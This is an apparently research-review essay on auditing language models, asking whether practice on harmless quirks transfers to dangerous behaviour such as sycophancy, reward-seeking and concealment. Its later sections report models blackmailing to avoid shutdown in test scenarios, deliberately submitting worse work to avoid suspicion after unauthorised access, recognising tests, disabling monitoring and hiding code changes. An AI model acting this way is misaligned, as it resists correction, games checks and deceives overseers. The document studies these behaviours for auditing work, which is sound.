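The test also needs a control, because removing any data can weaken a behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice, removing the examples selected by the probe produced a 16.0-point fall, but removing random examples produced a 4.8-point fall, so only the other 11.2 points can be attributed to the probe's choice of examples.

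A failed retraining test is harder to interpret, because a habit that survives deleting the suspected answers may still disappear when they are replaced, as Gemini's confusion about the year did. It is therefore worth trying replacement before rejecting an explanation.

### Choosing a practice target

How closely a planted quirk must resemble a natural one depends on the target model's purpose. In *Three types of model organism*, Ward (2026) distinguishes models that show how a failure could arise in ordinary training, models that researchers build to have a certain property, and worst cases meant to be harder than the real problem. Ward counts AuditBench among the worst cases. But successfully auditing a model that leaks its secret in answers to unrelated questions gives no assurance about auditing a model that doesn't.

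For practice at auditing natural quirks, the failures described above suggest seven criteria:

1. The quirk should appear about as often as the natural behaviour it stands for, and equally often in every version that researchers compare. Otherwise a tool may seem to fail only because the quirk is weaker, as may have happened when Minder and colleagues mixed in web text.
2. It should stay in its context. Researchers can check this with unrelated prompts, on which the trained models in *The Model Organism Lottery* showed their quirks only 0.14% of the time on average.
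3. The training data should contain examples of the quirk but no descriptions of it, since AuditBench's document-trained models repeated such descriptions unprompted.
4. Comparing activations on unrelated text should not be enough to reveal the subject, as it was for most of the 33 models with planted behaviours.
5. The model should otherwise chat, reason and follow instructions like the original, unlike the models with the hidden car-buying rule. Passing these checks is not proof of realism, because researchers could train a model to do well on them.
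6. The target should come in several versions, made with different recipes and base models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the recipe that was easiest to read for one quirk was often not the easiest for another.
7. Auditors should be able to test their explanation by retraining, with random removal as a control. Censored models fail this test because their training data is private, whereas the Olmo models pass it.

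## What carries over from harmless quirks to dangerous behaviour?

A practice target could meet all seven criteria and still prepare auditors poorly, because dangerous behaviour may differ from a quirk in ways that no training recipe reproduces. Whether practice on quirks helps depends on which parts of an audit stay the same when the behaviour is dangerous.

### The case for transfer

The argument rests on three premises:

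1. Harmless and dangerous behaviours come from the same training, which strengthens whatever earns reward or appears in the examples.
2. The methods for tracing a behaviour work the same way whether or not it does harm.
3. An auditor can notice, measure and describe a dangerous behaviour well enough to start tracing it.

The first two premises have some direct support. Goodfire used a probe to trace weakened refusals in OLMo 2 to particular preference pairs. The penalty that stopped goblins from spreading between prompts also stopped a model from cheating on coding problems.

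Soon after OpenAI explained the goblins, one commentator used them to defend a bolder form of the first premise. The commentator compared them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. Both cases, the commentator argued, involve a narrow reward, a shortcut that happens to earn it, and a habit that persists in settings where the reward never applied. None of this requires an AI with plans of its own. The goblin habit grew without any strategy, so a common objection to paperclip scenarios, that a runaway AI would avoid building more powerful successors for fear of losing control of them, doesn't apply to it.

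This is a good argument for the first premise, but it covers only part of the danger. Bostrom's catastrophe also requires an AI that pursues goals and gathers resources for them, as the commentator accepts. The commentator also concedes that people noticed the goblins because the habit came down to a single noun, which a text search finds at once. This counts against the third premise, because other rewards may instead change how often a model uses its tools, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or how it frames an ambiguous question. The commentator suspects that rewards leak like this far more often than anyone notices, which is plausible but hard to check because a simple text search wouldn't find such changes.

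A critic on a forum called OpenAI's fix superficial and warned that a superintelligent AI would not let its developers undo such a mistake. The first criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its data as well as telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins. The warning has more merit, because every retraining test assumes that developers can still change the model and that it won't interfere. A goblin habit gives a model no reason to interfere, so practising on one can't test this assumption.

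### GPT-4o's flattery

A year before it explained the goblins, OpenAI had to explain a more serious habit. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

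An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. The total reward is a weighted average of the three.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of new signal A | Weight of new signal B | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
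| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | −0.04 |

A developer who tested A and B separately would approve both. If an auditor later removed either one, the honest answer would score highest again, and the auditor might blame that signal alone. To see that A and B caused the problem together, the auditor would have to test all four combinations, or 32 if there were five suspected changes. The goblins were easier to trace because one reward stood out.

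OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to rely on the evaluation and trial results. The trial results included users' thumbs-up ratings, so they partly measured success by the same approval that the new reward encouraged.

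By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback protected users, but it reversed all the changes at once and so didn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI's account includes no retraining test that separates the effects of the changes.

In both of OpenAI's cases, people sensed a problem before the measurements showed one. They could measure the goblin quirk by counting a word, but the testers who noticed sycophancy had only an impression, and a favourable user trial outweighed it.

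### When a friendly tone brings errors with it

Some of the harm in a case like GPT-4o's might come from the friendly tone itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote responses from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then fine-tuned the models on the results.

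The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for model and task. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages, so it presumably describes particular combinations of model, task and context.

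Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' extra errors. A general loss of capability does not explain them either, because the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

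Given this result, a visible change of tone may come with a loss of accuracy that standard tests miss, so a new verbal habit is a reason to check what else has changed. Finding the cause would be harder than it was for the goblins. The warm responses were supposed to say the same things as the originals, so an auditor who searched the training data for false claims would probably find few, and would have to consider the tone itself as the cause.

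### Harm is harder to count than a word

Sycophancy has no marker that a text search could find. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies five ways of measuring it, from asking the model "Are you sure?" to having another model grade its responses. The review found that studies rarely involve people in the assessment, and that their differing definitions make results hard to compare. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes benchmarks that each isolate one form of sycophancy. One measures how quickly a model gives in under repeated pressure, and another measures how far it flatters a user's self-image. Wu and colleagues point to two tests of resistance to pushback that rank models differently, so the choice of test can change the conclusion.

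Asking users doesn't settle the matter. Wu and colleagues also describe three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, in which advice that validated the participants left them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The participants still rated the validating assistants more highly, so user ratings can improve as the problem gets worse. A count of goblin mentions doesn't have this flaw, though it may be a poor guide to what matters.

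Auditors usually have to rely on a judge model, whose mistakes can hide a real change. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2% of responses. With an error-free text search, the formula used earlier for goblin rates requires about 23,500 responses from each model to detect the rise. Now suppose that a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other responses:

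- Flagged before: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% = 1.09%
- Flagged after: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% = 1.18%

The doubling now looks like a rise of 8%, and detecting it takes about 222,000 responses from each model. Even that many is enough only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models. If the judge wrongly flags warm responses more often than plain ones, a change in tone alone could look like a change in harm.

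### Rare behaviour

Many dangerous behaviours would be rare even in a model that is prone to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to estimate, before a release, how often a new model will misbehave. Researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A judge model checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to test the predictions. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

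When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. An auditor who relied on the prediction would expect to need about 176,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, when about 8,500 would be enough at the real rate.

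The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including in the tools the model could use. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, no prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

A verbal tic could help auditors improve simulations of real conversations. They could count the same word in simulated and real conversations, and because a text search counts words exactly, any difference would come from the simulation or from chance. But real conversations only reveal behaviour that users happen to provoke. A model that would misuse access to a company's email may never get that access in an ordinary chat, and Williams and colleagues still consider purpose-built stress tests crucial for such cases.

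### Behaviour that looks right

Some dangerous traits may produce no odd behaviour. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any automated process that scores its output. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims. The two behave differently only when the grader rewards something else or is absent.

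Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them using harmless coding habits. A Python programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension, and can put text in single or double quotation marks. The choice rarely matters, which makes it a convenient marker. The method has three steps:

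1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents stating that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that state the reverse.
3. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count the comprehensions.

If the copies follow the grader's supposed taste, the model is seeking reward. The researchers express the difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers comprehensions) − logit(rate when users prefer them)

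Here logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). With invented rates of 80% and 30%, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.23. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds allow a fair comparison between habits that start out common and those that start out rare.

The documents have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. An earlier version described only one authority's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured Python comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote more of them. When the documents included a conflict, the method correctly identified whom each of three models had learned to please, at least on short Python tasks.

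The researchers then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. They also replaced the coding habits with a choice that matters, between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
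|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An auditor who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two. These results cover coding tasks and unfinished models, not the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have favoured one authority in ways the researchers didn't intend.

Using a harmless habit as a measuring tool is the most promising link so far between quirks and dangerous behaviour. The habit is easy to count, but the researchers knew what to test for, partly because models had already written about their graders in their reasoning. In the first auditing game, chocolate in a recipe gave the auditors a clue to start from, but a reward-seeking model with a good grader would leave no such clue.

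### Concealment

Nobody has reported a model trying to hide a goblin quirk. But models sometimes adapt to tests of reward-seeking, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues taught models beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. When a prompt openly described a conflict between users and the grader, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a similar choice as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. An auditor would have recorded both answers as good behaviour.

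A model's written reasoning doesn't always help auditors. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. They also cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

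Planted quirks offer some practice at auditing models that conceal their behaviour, since AuditBench's models and the model in the first auditing game were trained to keep their quirks secret. But that training covered only particular kinds of question, and a model that recognises an audit and works out what the auditor hopes to see could adapt to new ones. Researchers could test auditors against that kind of adaptation by planting a harmless quirk in a model that gains something by hiding it, but not by training a model to imitate denials.

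### Fixing the test and not the model

An auditor who finds a dangerous behaviour may still repair the wrong thing. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional test scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations:

- Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
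- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had left a gap. It consisted mostly of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on how AIs behave in the stories it had read during pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness preserved these gains and added to them.

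The methods that traced quirks have trouble when the cause is a gap in the training data. Attribution ranks the examples in a dataset, so it can't identify missing ones. The researchers also couldn't run the usual retraining test, which removes the suspected data. They could only add what they thought was missing, which gives weaker evidence about the cause.

They tried several additions. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three kinds of test scenario: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

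| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasons given | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but Kutasov and colleagues report different results on a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the advice data produced the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on test-like scenarios can leave a developer worse off than before, because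 the tests stop revealing the problem while most of it remains. Progress on the blackmail tests in general calls for the same caution. When Anthropic later explored a broad range of simulated workplaces, it still found AI agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

Practice on quirks could wrongly teach auditors to consider a problem fixed once the reported symptom, such as talk of goblins, disappears. A better exercise would hold back some of the evidence, for instance by training the model against mentioning goblins and gremlins and then counting its mentions of raccoons and pigeons. If it still mentions the other creatures, the training has suppressed particular words without removing the underlying habit.

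### Predicting misalignment from a dataset

If auditors could recognise dangerous training data by reading it, they might not have to wait for the behaviour to appear. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can do this. They used more than 5,000 questions, each naming a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy or deception. The AI system gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure clearly more common, beyond the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes.

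The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. Ten of the datasets teach a specific fault, six contain harmless questions and answers, and 16 contain ordinary chat data, mostly with bad examples mixed in. To establish the correct forecasts, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. They kept the five strongest models and some of the datasets out of the forecasters' training, so the final test used models and data that were new to the forecasters.

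Their best forecaster splits the job into four signals and combines them by logistic regression:

probability = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

- α is how often this type of failure appeared across other models and datasets.
- γ is a language model's rating, after it reads samples of the dataset, of how coherently the data pushes towards this failure.
- B is the highest such rating across all types of failure.
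- b is how often the model already fails before fine-tuning.
- The weights w come from the training questions, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
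| Best general-purpose model with a plain prompt (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| The four signals combined by regression | 0.801 |

On a balanced set of questions, the best forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. The failures appeared in about 22% of test cases, so a forecaster that always predicted 22% would score about 0.17. Reading the data therefore helps, but a developer who relied on these forecasts would still make many mistakes.

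The regression relies almost entirely on B, so it mostly detects whether a dataset encourages bad behaviour of any kind. Harmful data may be easier to recognise than the source of a quirk, because a reader knows that bad medical advice is a problem but has no reason to be suspicious of a goblin. This advantage disappears when the data looks innocent, as the warm responses probably did. The benchmark also leaves out reinforcement learning, where both the goblins and GPT-4o's flattery arose, and all its datasets are small.

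Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter ordinary chat data. Models trained on the filtered data usually gave fewer misaligned answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In open-ended conversations run by Petri, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which skills carry over?

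Practice on quirks probably helps least with noticing a problem. Both of OpenAI's cases suggest that developers should follow up vague complaints even when the numbers look fine. That lesson applies to any behaviour, but it doesn't help when the behaviour looks right, or when the model behaves well because it has recognised a test.

Most measurement skills should carry over. Baselines, sample sizes and fresh data for testing a suspicion work the same way whether an auditor is studying lies or overuse of the word "goblin". Counting single words gives no practice in using an imperfect judge, but studying some other quirks does. For example, an auditor who uses a judge to decide whether a sentence needed "it's not X, it's Y" has to check the judge's opinion against people's.

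Describing when a behaviour occurs seems to carry over well. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Describing when the problem occurred pointed to a possible cause, as it did for models that swear when they are stuck.

Tracing a behaviour to its cause has worked for dangerous behaviour when the cause was visible in the data, as with the weakened refusals. It remains largely untested on causes that involve several rewards at once or a gap in training. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for two incidents it disclosed in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

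Retraining a model to fix a quirk and then checking the result is a method that carries over to dangerous behaviour, as long as the check includes situations the retraining didn't target. Fixing harmless quirks can't show whether a much more capable model would resist retraining.

All of this concerns methods, and no published experiment seems to have tested directly whether practice on quirks makes an auditor better at finding dangerous behaviour. Rosu and Wang's auditor carried its skill over to AuditBench, but its training wasn't limited to harmless behaviours. A direct test would train one copy of an auditing agent only on harmless quirks and another on harmful behaviours that are just as frequent and visible. Both copies and an untrained one would then audit the same new models, some with harmful behaviours and some with nothing to find.
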